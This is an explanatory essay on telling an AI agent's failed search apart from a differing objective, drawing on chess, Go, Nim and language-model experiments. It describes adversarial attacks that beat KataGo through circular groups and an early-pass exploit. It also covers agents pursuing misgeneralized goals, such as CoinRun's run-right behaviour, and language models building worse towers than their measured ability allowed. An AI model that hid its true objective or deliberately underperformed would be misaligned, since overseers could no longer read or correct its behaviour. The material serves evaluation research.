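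| Wants as many points as possible | Exact | Exact |

Writing the table first shows that the pair cannot distinguish between the top three explanations. Forbidding the slack move helps to distinguish the third from the other two. To distinguish between the first two, the tester can add a position in which the policy network already favours the exact move. An indifferent agent will play that move even at low stakes, while an agent that prefers narrow wins will still give points away.

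The tester should also decide in advance how to count moves that fit none of the predictions. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5, an agent might take the whole heap of 4. That move loses the game and collects seven counters in total, one fewer than the collector's best move would. Someone who has seen the result could call this move a near miss by a collector or a plain mistake, depending on which explanation they prefer.

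## How learned agents fail to find the best move

An AlphaZero-type agent can miss the best move because its policy network gives that move too little probability, because its value network misjudges the resulting position, or because the search budget runs out before the search has corrected those errors. A language model can also misread the board or the rules, and then pick a move that would be good in a different position.

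These failures often combine. Suppose that the search has not yet tried the best move, and that the move's value term is 0.5 below the score of the current favourite. With *k* = 1.5 in the search formula, the search first tries the move when

1.5 · P · √N = 0.5

If the policy network gives the move 10% probability, that takes about 11 simulations. At 0.1%, it takes about 111,000. In the second case, a tester could correctly blame either a poor policy or too few simulations.

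### Chess endgames with known results

Haque and colleagues at the University of Alberta ran Leela Chess Zero version 0.27 on nine endgames with three or four pieces, counting the kings. They included every distinct won or drawn position in which a wrong move could change the result. They used a strong network and a weak one that had received only 60 training updates. The table totals the mistakes in the six four-piece endgames, which contain 20.6 million positions.

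| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

Search removed more than 98% of the strong network's mistakes. In the three-piece endgames, that network made five mistakes without search and none with it. But the strong network without search did better than the weak one with 400 simulations, so this much search did not make up for poor training.

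In the queen-versus-rook endgame, the strong network with 400 simulations made its remaining mistakes only at the greater decision depths, where the agent has to look furthest ahead. Without search, it erred more often at depths that few positions have. Haque and colleagues did not check whether such positions are also rare in Leela's training games, leaving that to later work.

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller extended the comparison to Stockfish 15.1, Leela 0.29.0 and endgames with up to five pieces. They sampled 1% of the five-piece positions. Without search, the two programs made these mistakes.

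| Positions | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 1.47% | 1.32% |
| Drawn | 1.67% | 1.07% |

These figures understate Stockfish's usual strength, because its network only evaluates positions and the program normally relies on a deep search. The experimenters also set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish offered. If that setting weakens an engine by making it choose worse moves on purpose, some of its errors were deliberate rather than failures to find the best move. When both programs searched 400 nodes in four of the harder sets, they made far fewer mistakes and the difference between them narrowed.

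Some errors came in positions that a person would find easy. With a queen and rook against a lone pawn, Stockfish was attacking the pawn in 87% of the won positions it misplayed, compared with 57.5% of those it played correctly. Sadmine and colleagues point out that human players rarely miss the chance to take that pawn. Stockfish erred in only 0.26% of these positions, but a tester who assumed that mistakes in such simple positions must be deliberate would have been wrong about all of these errors.

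### How long the search needs

Haque and colleagues also tracked the search in individual positions. The table shows the strong network's initial estimates for two of them, with values on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Position | Move | True result | Policy probability | First value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen endgame | Queen to g1 | Win | 9.7% | 0.35 |
| | Queen to a1 | Draw | 10.7% | 0.01 |
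| King move | King to d3 | Win | 28.4% | 0.85 |
| | King to d5 | Win | 27.8% | 0.39 |
| | King to c3 | Draw | 32.3% | 0.91 |

In the queen endgame, the policy network gave the drawing move a slightly higher probability than the winning one, but the value network scored the winning move clearly higher. After a few simulations, the winning move ranked first in the search.

In the other position, both networks preferred the drawing move. It kept the highest average value for about 6,000 simulations, until the winning move, king to d3, caught up. Leela plays the most visited move, so it chose king to d3 only at about 12,000 simulations, once that move had also caught up in visits. A tester who stopped at 1,600, the usual maximum in this study, would have seen a strong program repeatedly choose a draw over a win while rating the drawing move very highly.

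A short search can even override a correct policy. In another endgame, a pawn move to d4 won and a king move to b3 drew. The policy network gave the pawn move 35.6% and the king move 34.8%, but the value network rated the king move slightly higher. The search chose the king move with up to 1,600 simulations. At 2,200 it was deep enough to confirm the win, and Leela played the pawn move from 2,700 onward.

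Haque and colleagues obtained these counts with Leela's "smart pruning" switched off. This feature stops the search of less promising moves early, so a standard installation may need a different number of simulations.

### Go endgames where more search hurt

Husna and Müller tested KataGo version 1.12.4 on the endgame problems they had solved exactly. The table shows the share of positions in which KataGo's strong network chose a winning move, averaged over five runs.

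| Positions | Number | Without search | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original book problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| The same problems with firmer boundaries | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from the solver's games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Many of the easier positions have between four and ten winning moves, while the book problems have only one or two. Knife-edge positions resemble the book problems, so a program's high accuracy in ordinary endgames is weak evidence of how often it should find the best move in a knife-edge position.

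Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily, though only to about 60% on the hard problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. In one problem with four winning moves, KataGo began choosing a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched longer. Its estimated win rate for the losing moves stayed high throughout.

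KataGo made the opposite error in the book problem where it gave nearly all its visits to a losing move. It rated every move below 40%, including the only one that wins. In both problems, the value estimates were nearly the same for winning and losing moves, and more visits mostly averaged the same errors.

An agent that rates two moves about equally may be indifferent between them, or it may have failed to notice that one of them loses. A tester can tell these cases apart only by knowing the exact result of both moves.

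KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors of similar value, where it often played a simple capture worth slightly less. Husna and Müller say their experiments were not detailed enough to explain why. In matches against the solver, KataGo with 500 visits a move kept the win in 90.8% of the games that started from positions in the solver's own games.

In positions from the solver's games where one move's incentive dominated the rest, KataGo with 100 visits played a winning move 97.6% of the time but the move with the best incentive only 85.0% of the time. The 12.6-point difference consists of slack moves, which still won but did not have the best incentive.

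### Nim and the move that the search ignored

Nim is harder for a network than its simple formula suggests, because removing a single counter anywhere can change the result. In *Impartial Games*, Bei Zhou and Søren Riis trained AlphaZero-type agents on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The journal *Machine Learning* has since published the work, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026).

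| Starting heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Positions the value network judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 46,080 | 60 | Over 60% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% |

Guessing would also be right about half the time. With seven heaps, the policy network was hardly better than random at picking winning moves either. The agents' ratings against their own earlier versions still rose during training, but with seven heaps they levelled off after about 420 rounds.

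The most instructive position has heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, which brings the nim-sum to zero. The policy network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight counters from that heap, which loses. Zhou and Riis report the share of the search that went to the winning move, and multiplying that share by the number of simulations gives the number of visits to the move.

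| Simulations | Share for the winning move | Approximate visits |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.56% | 1 |
| 1,024 | 0.09% | 1 |
| 65,536 | 0.0015% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 0.00021% | 9 |

The value network correctly rated taking eight counters as a losing move, at −0.99. Playing it would not show that the agent lost deliberately, even though the agent had evaluated the move as lost, because it had not recognized a winning move that it could reject. Its other favoured moves also lose, and it had rated them from −0.74 to −0.88.

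Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to the policy network's overconfidence, but the value network probably also undervalued the winning move. The search visited that move, and if the value network had rated the result as a win, the move's score would have risen far above the others and the search would have returned to it. This is an inference from the search formula, because Zhou and Riis give no value for the move.

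A value network's correct evaluation of the best move does not show that the agent considered the move and turned it down. A tester can feed any position to the network and get an estimate, even if the agent's search never reached that position. A correct estimate shows only that the network could have helped the agent choose the move.

A six-heap position shows why the search budget still matters. With heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the only winning move is to take the whole heap of 10. The four moves the policy network ranked highest all lose, and the value network wrongly rated one of them at 0.62. After 1,024 simulations the winning move had only about three visits, and the search looked as unlikely to succeed as it had in the five-heap position. But by 65,536 simulations the winning move had 53.7% of the visits, and by 4.2 million it had 99.1%.

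The agent fails in another way on the seven-heap starting position. Zhou and Riis list three winning moves, but the nim-sum shows that one of them, taking seven from the heap of nine, loses. (Taking three from that heap wins.) The two listed moves that do win received about 48,000 and 27,000 of the 4.2 million visits. The search visited both moves many times but did not single them out, because the value network rated almost every position as even.

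To test whether the networks were at fault, Zhou and Riis replaced them with lookup tables in the five-heap game. The tables were about 80% accurate, roughly twice as accurate as the policy network was at choosing moves. In another experiment, they kept the networks but let each player take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the policy network learned it within ten rounds of training.

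Given these controls, the nim-sum is a more likely cause of the failure than the training procedure. But Zhou and Riis used only one type of network, which treats the order of the heaps as meaningful even though it makes no difference in Nim. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* describes a network that also receives the previous position, so it can learn how to respond to the opponent's last change. An agent with different inputs therefore may not fail at Nim in the same way.

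### Positions unlike the training games

In chess, a *fortress* is a defensive arrangement that the opponent cannot break through, however many extra pieces they have. Penrose positions, named after the physicist Roger Penrose, are among the best-known examples for testing computers. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected 53 fortresses and similar positions. AlphaZero solved 3.64% of these positions when given a million simulations for each.

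In the original Penrose position, White can draw by moving the king to a neighbouring white square, and every other move loses. AlphaZero's policy network gave all legal moves about the same probability. Its value network predicted a win for White, and search then changed the prediction to a loss, which was also wrong.

The experimenters next let AlphaZero start some of its training games from these positions, without showing it the solutions. It then solved 96.23% of them. Because the reward stayed the same, this is unusually good evidence that the original agent had failed to find the best moves. If its objective had favoured the worse moves, training from these positions should not have made it abandon them.

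The practice carried over to similar positions. After Zahavy and colleagues trained AlphaZero on part of the set, it solved 88.24% of the rest, but it solved only 11.76% when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on a different one. They used a smaller, weaker version of AlphaZero in all these experiments, so the 88.24% probably understates what the full program could do.

Go programs have a comparable weakness with circular groups, chains of stones that close into a ring. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) describe training an adversary to beat KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to build such a ring, slowly surrounds it from outside, and captures it. KataGo evaluates the ring as almost impossible to capture until it is too late to save it.

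| KataGo's search | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations per move | 96% |
| 10 million simulations per move | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 simulations per move. Extra search helped KataGo, but even 10 million simulations did not overcome the value network's misjudgement. The same adversary also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, another strong program, without training against either. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy and beat KataGo and Leela Zero himself.

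KataGo's objective doesn't reward losing a large group and the game with it, so KataGo lost because it failed to find the right defence. These results date from July 2023, when attempts to fix the weakness had not succeeded. Later versions may respond differently.

### Did KataGo pass too early?

Gleave and colleagues had earlier found another way to beat KataGo, and people still disagree about whether it exposes a mistake. The adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo take the rest of the board. It then places a few stones inside KataGo's area and passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game.

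The experimenters used KataGo's version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are designed for computers. This version removes only stones that are certain to die. The adversary's scattered stones could have lived if KataGo had never defended, so they stayed on the board. An empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player, so KataGo lost most of its territory and the game. Two human players would have agreed that the adversary's stones were dead, and KataGo would have won easily.

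Some Go players objected that the attack did not expose a real weakness, since it works only under computer rules. Gleave and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under these rules more than any others and has no separate representation of how people play. They suggest that KataGo's success under human rules is largely luck.

Passing is an outcome error under the computer rules, because it gives up a win, but it is a good move under the human ones. Both sides are therefore right, each under different rules. The objection shows how easily a scoring mismatch can be mistaken for a blind spot, but the reply is stronger if the question is whether KataGo had mastered the rules it trained on.

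A tester can separate these explanations by scoring the same position under both sets of rules and checking which set the program's search uses. After the adversary passes, KataGo's own pass ends the game, so a search with the right rules can get the exact result from a single simulation. If the program still passes, the tester should suspect the rule settings before the network. The developers could block this attack by hard-coding KataGo not to pass in unfavourable positions, but no such simple rule fixed its problem with circular groups.

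### When a language model misreads the board

A language model usually receives a chess position as text and has to work out where the pieces stand. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes between misreading the current board, losing track of it over several moves, and misjudging how good a move is. An observer who sees only a bad move cannot tell which error caused it.

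*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) found that, in chess commentary, open-weight models often put pieces on the wrong squares or suggested illegal continuations. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly read the current board correctly, but their longer variations stopped making sense after several moves. Tools for querying the board and checking legality removed most of these errors, but the models still missed defences and misjudged tactics.

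The same problem appears in actual games. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had models play chess from a text description and the full list of earlier moves, without a list of legal moves, and counted the retries after each illegal or badly formatted move. The best Gemini models averaged fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five. A common error was leaving the king in check.

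In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that memorized openings partly explain this. A model can't rely on a familiar opening in a hand-built test position, so it may misread the position more often than expected from its overall record.

Giving the model a list of legal moves makes illegal moves less common but does not eliminate them. In *ChessArena* (2025), GPT-4.1 produced a legal move 98.2% of the time with such a list and 68.4% of the time without one. *LLM CHESS* (2025) reports that models sometimes chose an illegal move even when given a list. It attributes 62.1% of the failed responses to wrongly formatted actions and 37.9% to illegal moves, so a tester should record the two kinds of failure separately.

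A legal move can also come from misreading the board. The tester can ask the model to write out the current position before it moves, and also the position that would follow the best move and the likely reply. If the model gets both positions right and still plays the worse move, misreading is an unlikely explanation. Many models will fail this check. When models in *ChessArena* played without seeing the board, DeepSeek-R1 reconstructed it correctly only 5% of the time.

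### Checks for a failed search

For an AlphaZero-type agent, four checks help to locate the failure. They all keep the network and objective fixed.

| Check | Outcome | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the search budget | The agent switches to the best move and stays with it | An objective that favours the worse move |
| | The agent does not switch | Only a budget that was slightly too small |
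| Compare the policy network with the search | Only the policy network picks the best move | A policy network that overlooks the move |
| | Only the search picks the best move | Inability to find the move in normal play |
| Evaluate the position after the best move | The value network rates it as good for the agent | A misjudgement of that position |
| | The value network rates it as bad | Neglect by the policy network as the only cause |
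| Force the search to start with the best move | It now scores higher than the move played | An objective that favours the worse move |
| | It still scores lower | Neglect of the first move as the only cause |

The tester should try several larger search budgets and repeat each run. KataGo briefly found a winning move in one Go problem and then dropped it, so a single switch to or from the winning move proves little. Failure to find the move with a larger budget is also weak evidence, because 12,000 simulations were enough in the chess endgame but 4.2 million were not enough in Nim.

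A tester can expect the policy network to play much worse without the search. Zahavy and colleagues put the difference for AlphaZero at about 1,000 Elo points. An error that appears only with the search off is therefore not evidence of what the complete agent would choose.

AlphaZero-type networks rate a position for the player to move. In the position after the best move, that player is the opponent, so a value of −0.9 is good for the agent. The tester should also check how many visits the move received in the original search. A good rating with only one or two visits suggests that the search barely explored the move. If the move has a good rating and thousands of visits, positions deeper in the search pulled its average down.

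Forcing the first move of the search is the most informative check, as long as the tester also runs a forced search of the same size on the move the agent played. Otherwise, one move's estimate may come from millions of simulations and the other's from only a few.

Even when the policy network gives the correct first move a substantial probability, the search may neglect a later move. *Impartial Games* describes a position from a game against Stockfish 12 in which Leela missed a forced mate in five after searching more than a million nodes. The policy network gave the correct first move a probability of 16.5%, second only to a check with 35.9%. The search is unlikely to have ignored a move with that much probability, so it more likely missed a later move in the mating sequence.

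The tester can force the second correct move of the winning line, then the third, and so on, running a new search after each. As the end of the game approaches, the search reaches finished games and depends less on the value network's estimates. If the rating jumps to a win partway through, the earlier ratings were mistaken and the agent had failed to find the move. If the agent still rates the line as bad one move from winning, and the search has examined that last move, a failed search can no longer explain the agent's choice.

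## What a deviation shows about the agent's objective

Suppose an agent facing heaps of 3, 4 and 5 takes the whole heap of 5, and the checks for a failed search find nothing. The tester needs four premises to conclude that the agent is collecting counters instead of trying to win.

1. The tester knows the best move for winning.
2. The agent could have found it.
3. A rival objective, here collecting counters, predicts the move that the agent played.
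4. No other explanation predicts that move as well.

Even if all four hold, the conclusion is only probable, because the explanation that fits best can still be wrong.

### Where the argument can fail

In Nim, the nim-sum proves which move is best, but only under a given set of rules and for a player who makes no mistakes afterwards. As with KataGo's early passes, the tester has to check which rules the agent's program applies. It is harder to defend the assumption that the agent will make no later mistakes, though this is mostly not a problem in positions with a short, easy follow-up.

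Whether the agent could have found the best move is much less certain. In Nim, an agent can correctly rate a losing move as lost while its search almost ignores the winning one. The question is even harder to settle for a genuine collector, because its training never rewarded winning and so gave it no reason to learn how. It may take the heap of 5 both because it prefers counters and because it cannot find the winning move. The tester's best response is to use the control with heaps of 4 and 5, where a collector gives up no counters by making the winning move.

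A rival objective is also easy to invent afterwards. After seeing the agent take the heap of 5, someone could propose that it takes as many counters as it can, that it favors heaps with an odd number of counters, or that it favors the last heap in the row, and all three would predict that move. The remedy is to name the objectives first and then test them on new positions. In a row of heaps of 8, 5 and 6, the first objective predicts taking the 8, the second the 5, and the third the 6.

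That still leaves explanations nobody has thought of. All empirical work has this problem, and researchers usually deal with it by comparing the explanations they have. The problem is worse for objectives, because a general method can produce alternative objectives that fit every move the agent will ever make.

### Every policy fits many objectives

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's move in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a policy into two parts. The *reward function* R scores the available moves in each situation, and the *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits a policy π if

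p(R) = π

The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. One such planner outputs π whatever the reward function is. So even complete knowledge of the agent's moves does not rule out any reward function.

All of these pairs produce the same move from heaps of 3, 4 and 5.

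| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To win | Badly, by always emptying the largest heap |
| To collect as many counters as possible | Perfectly |
| To collect as few counters as possible | Perfectly wrongly, by always choosing the worst move for its aim |
| Nothing | It plays a fixed policy and ignores rewards |
| To play exactly the moves that it does play | By taking the highest immediate reward |

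This move is therefore equally consistent with an agent that wants to win but plans badly and one that plans well but wants counters. Testing a new position can rule out an agent that always empties the largest heap, but not one that wants nothing, because any move is consistent with having no goal. If the tester could assume that the agent plans perfectly, watching it in enough different environments would narrow down its reward. Without that assumption, more observation may not help.

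The natural response is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length K of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Start with the simplest pair that fits. Applying its planner to its reward gives the policy, and this takes only a little extra code. Turning the policy into a planner that ignores rewards takes a little more. If *c* is the total overhead, then

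K(planner that ignores rewards, no reward) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c

An empty explanation is therefore always among the simplest. Reversing the signs of both parts also takes very little code, so the perfect collector and the perfectly wrong counter-avoider are about equally simple. The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since a language could be designed to give the true pair a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting the program's running time doesn't solve the problem.

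They also conjecture that the true pair for a human is much more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify when people err and by how much. This applies less clearly to game programs, whose rewards and search formulas are short. But the sign reversal alone means that we can't use simplicity to choose between an objective and its opposite.

Looking at how an agent reaches its move can help identify its objective. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, but Bob has played the hand very confidently. She calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that four tens are unlikely, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be convinced by his confidence that he has them. The two rewards are opposites, and the call is sensible under either. If Alice were a program, someone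 reading her code could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when they are high or when they are low, but would still have to establish that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance.

A tester can sometimes learn more about an agent's objective by changing the reward, though most learned agents have no setting for this. When Morandin and colleagues switched SAI's search from maximizing winning chances to maximizing points, the same networks won by much larger margins. A planner that ignored rewards would have played the same way in both modes, so SAI is not such a planner.

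### What controls add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a goal from imperfect behaviour requires a *normative assumption*, one that can't be derived from the behaviour itself. They think people share enough of these assumptions to agree about one another's goals. Using control positions requires the assumption that the agent plans about as well in a contrast position as in the matched control.

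A formula shows what this assumption contributes. Let *e* be the probability that the agent fails to find the best move in a contrast position, and *w* the probability that it plays another move even though it found the best one. Its deviation rate is then

d = e + (1 − e) · w

Suppose the agent deviates in 40% of contrast positions. If *e* is 5%, then *w* is about 37%, and the agent often rejects a move it has found. If *e* is 40%, then *w* is zero and every deviation is a mistake. The contrast positions give only one equation for these two unknowns. The controls provide a value for *e*, but they measure it in different positions.

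An experiment with chess players shows how useful a good control can be. In the *centipede game*, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) used a version in which the first player gets $4 and the second $1 if the game stops at once. If the first player passes and the second stops, they get $2 and $8. The amounts keep growing, and after six passes the players get $256 and $64. On the last turn, the second player would do better to stop than to pass, so the first player should stop just before that. Repeating this reasoning back to the start implies that the first player should stop at once.

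Only 3.9% of first players ended the centipede game at their first move, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among them did. *Field centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) had reported 69% for chess players and 100% for Grandmasters. Passing could come from a failure to reason backwards, from generosity, or from a belief that the opponent will pass too. That belief would have been correct, since first players who passed earned $44.85 on average.

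To remove the other motives, Levitt and colleagues had the same people play a race to 100. Players took turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reached exactly 100 won $10 while the other got nothing. A player who reaches 10 can then reach 20, 30 and so on up to 100, whatever the opponent does. The prize is fixed, so a player would lose out of generosity only if they cared more about the opponent's payoff than their own.

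Fifteen players made no mistakes in the race games. In the centipede game, they passed on all ten of their first-turn decisions and stopped on only 17% of their turns overall. Players who had shown no skill in the race games passed about as often. Ten first-turn decisions is a small sample, but an inability to reason backwards is a poor explanation for why the fifteen players passed, since they had just reasoned backwards without error in the race games.

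The race game also shows how easily an attempt to match difficulty can fail. In a second version, players could add any number up to 10, which changed the key totals to 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89. A player reached the first key total and played perfectly from there in 57.3% of games in the first version but 12.6% in the second, although the prize and the reasoning were the same. A tester who used the first version to estimate competence in the second would have mistaken many errors for deliberate choices.

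Measuring the abilities that a task requires is another way to get a close match. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement contained random error. In a separate task, the experimenters recorded how accurately the model estimated the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it used that ability fully, and calculated its *goal-directedness* as

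(actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

For example, the score is 0.5 if random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16 cm, and towers built with its full ability would average 17 cm. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead adapts a method for inferring rewards from behaviour. Everitt and colleagues object that such measures do not separate an agent's pursuit of a goal from its ability to achieve it.

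The experimenters tested models available in March and April 2025, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task, and most built worse towers than their measuring ability allowed. Longer conversations did not explain the difference. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it.

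This method assumes that a small subtask requires less motivation than the whole task. Everitt and colleagues argue that their results support this assumption. If it were false, they reason, the models would have scored as fully goal-directed, or longer conversations would explain their worse performance on the whole task. But if a model was somewhat careless in the subtask too, its measured ability would still be too low and its goal-directedness score too high. A low score also doesn't show what the rival objective is. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with careful measurement.

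### Eight deviations in twenty positions

An invented example shows how far the statistics can go. An agent errs in 5% of control positions. In 20 contrast positions it deviates 8 times, always to the move that the rival objective predicts. If its error rate were also 5% in the contrast positions, and each position were independent of the others, the probability of 8 or more errors would be

Σ C(20, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.000003, for k from 8 to 20

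or about 3 in a million. We can therefore reject the hypothesis that the agent was making its usual mistakes at its usual rate. But 3 in a million is not the probability that the agent wants to win, because it may want to win and find the contrast positions harder. The next table shows how quickly the result weakens if they are.

| True error rate in contrast positions | Probability of 8 or more errors in 20 |
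|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0003% |
| 10% | 0.04% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 40% | 58% |

The 5% error rate is an estimate. If it comes from one error in 20 controls, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 25%. In that case, Fisher's exact test, which compares the two small samples directly, gives a probability of about 1 in 100. Twenty errors in 400 controls would give a much more precise estimate of the error rate.

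The independence of the positions matters as much. Suppose the 20 positions are really five positions in four orientations each, and the agent always gets all four copies of a position right or all four wrong. Eight failures out of 20 then amount to two out of five, which would happen about 2% of the time at a 5% error rate.

All eight deviations went to the predicted move, but an agent trying to win could produce the same result. Errors cluster on tempting moves, and a move that collects many counters may be one of them. If 90% of the agent's errors went to that move, all eight would do so 43% of the time, whereas this would almost never happen if its errors were spread evenly over ten wrong moves.

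An agent that pursued only the rival objective, with the same 5% error rate, would have deviated in about 19 of the 20 positions. The chance of it playing 12 or more correct moves is about 2 in 100 billion, so the results are even harder to reconcile with such an agent than with ordinary mistakes. They could come from an agent that gives some weight to both objectives, or from one that pursues only winning but has trouble with eight particular positions. The mixed objective becomes more likely if the deviations occur where deviating most advances the rival objective. If a similar agent trained only to win fails in the same eight positions, difficulty is the better explanation.

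### When the agent expects to go wrong later

A chess agent that finds the winning move in most control positions may still take a safe draw when a tablebase proves that another move wins. A preference for draws would predict this choice, but the agent may also have chosen the draw because it expects to make a mistake later in the winning line.

An AlphaZero-type agent needs no insight into its own weaknesses for this, because its value network can learn from training games to give a low value to theoretically won positions that the agent usually fails to win. Suppose again that the agent has a 90% chance of finding each difficult move and that any mistake loses the game.

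| Difficult moves required | Chance of winning | Better choice for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | Play for the win |
| 6 | 53% | Play for the win |
| 7 | 48% | Take the draw |
| 10 | 35% | Take the draw |

An agent that judges its own play correctly should switch to the draw once the win requires seven difficult moves, while one that prefers draws should take them however long the win is. But longer wins are also harder to find, so an agent that fails to find them could show the same switch.

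A more informative test starts the game just after the winning move and has the agent play it out many times against the same kind of opponent. If the agent wins 35 games out of 100 and loses 65, the winning line was worth −0.3 to it on AlphaZero's scale, compared with 0 for the draw, and it was right to take the draw. If it wins 95, any low estimate it gave the line was a mistake. Neither result is evidence that the agent prefers draws. That explanation becomes plausible only if the agent usually wins these games, rates the winning line above the draw, and still takes the draw.

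The tester can also promise a language model that an engine will finish the game for it after this move. A model that took the draw because it distrusted its own later play should now choose the winning move, if it believes the promise.

When the agent is right to take the draw, the move is an objective-driven deviation, but the objective is still the ordinary one, to score as many points as possible. A tester who correctly concludes that the agent chose the move deliberately can therefore still be wrong to infer that it has an unusual goal.

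### Testing one rival objective against another

Evidence for a rival objective is strongest when the agent pursues it competently in new situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such behavior in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

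In the coin experiment, *failures of capability*, where the agent died or got stuck, were counted separately from *failures of goal*, where it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. An agent that still sought the coin but had become incompetent should mostly die or get stuck. Placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures of goal.

The experimenters also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident. The trained agent missed the coin slightly less often than such an agent would, so it may not have ignored the coin completely. They counted failures of capability on levels like those used in training, where the coin was usually at the end. Running to the end of a level does not prove that the agent could reach a coin elsewhere, so the comparison assumes that competence carries over to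 levels with the coin in other places.

The agent's behaviour fitted two objectives, moving right and reaching the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the wall permeable. An agent whose objective was to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back, but this one ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Yet its value estimates were highest just before the wall. The part of the agent that chooses moves and the part that estimates value had learned different objectives, so "the agent's objective" is ambiguous here unless the tester specifies which part it refers to.

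In a simpler grid world, Langosco and colleagues estimated how likely it was that an agent was pursuing a goal rather than lacking competence. They compared how probable its path was if it was heading for some square with how probable it was under a mixture of arbitrary policies with no goal. An agent that competently went to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck after its starting position changed had a probability of 0.07. The method works because the list of possible goals is short and complete, with one for each accessible square. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible prior probabilities are hard to assign to goals in general, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

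### Mistakes that fit the agent's own beliefs

An agent can also misread a situation and choose well given what it believes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure this by reading a language model's beliefs from its internal activity. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to move through a maze to a goal square. It received the whole maze as text, and the experimenters could compute the best moves exactly.

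The model's moves became less accurate in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, but a useless key did. In mazes with a key and no door to open, 75% of the model's suboptimal moves went towards the key. In another set of mazes, where one of two equally short routes had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of its attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts, compared with 75.5% in identical mazes without the key.

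Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in an agent whose reward came from opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. They said it had learned the objective of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues treat their key as a distraction, and suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. In the first description the fault is in the reward, and in the second it is mostly in the planning. The behaviour doesn't obviously favour either.

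To find out what the model believed, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a *probe*, to reconstruct the maze from the model's activity before it started reasoning. They then found the best moves on each reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map, ranging from 37.4% to 88.4% depending on the maze. They conclude that many apparent failures come from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

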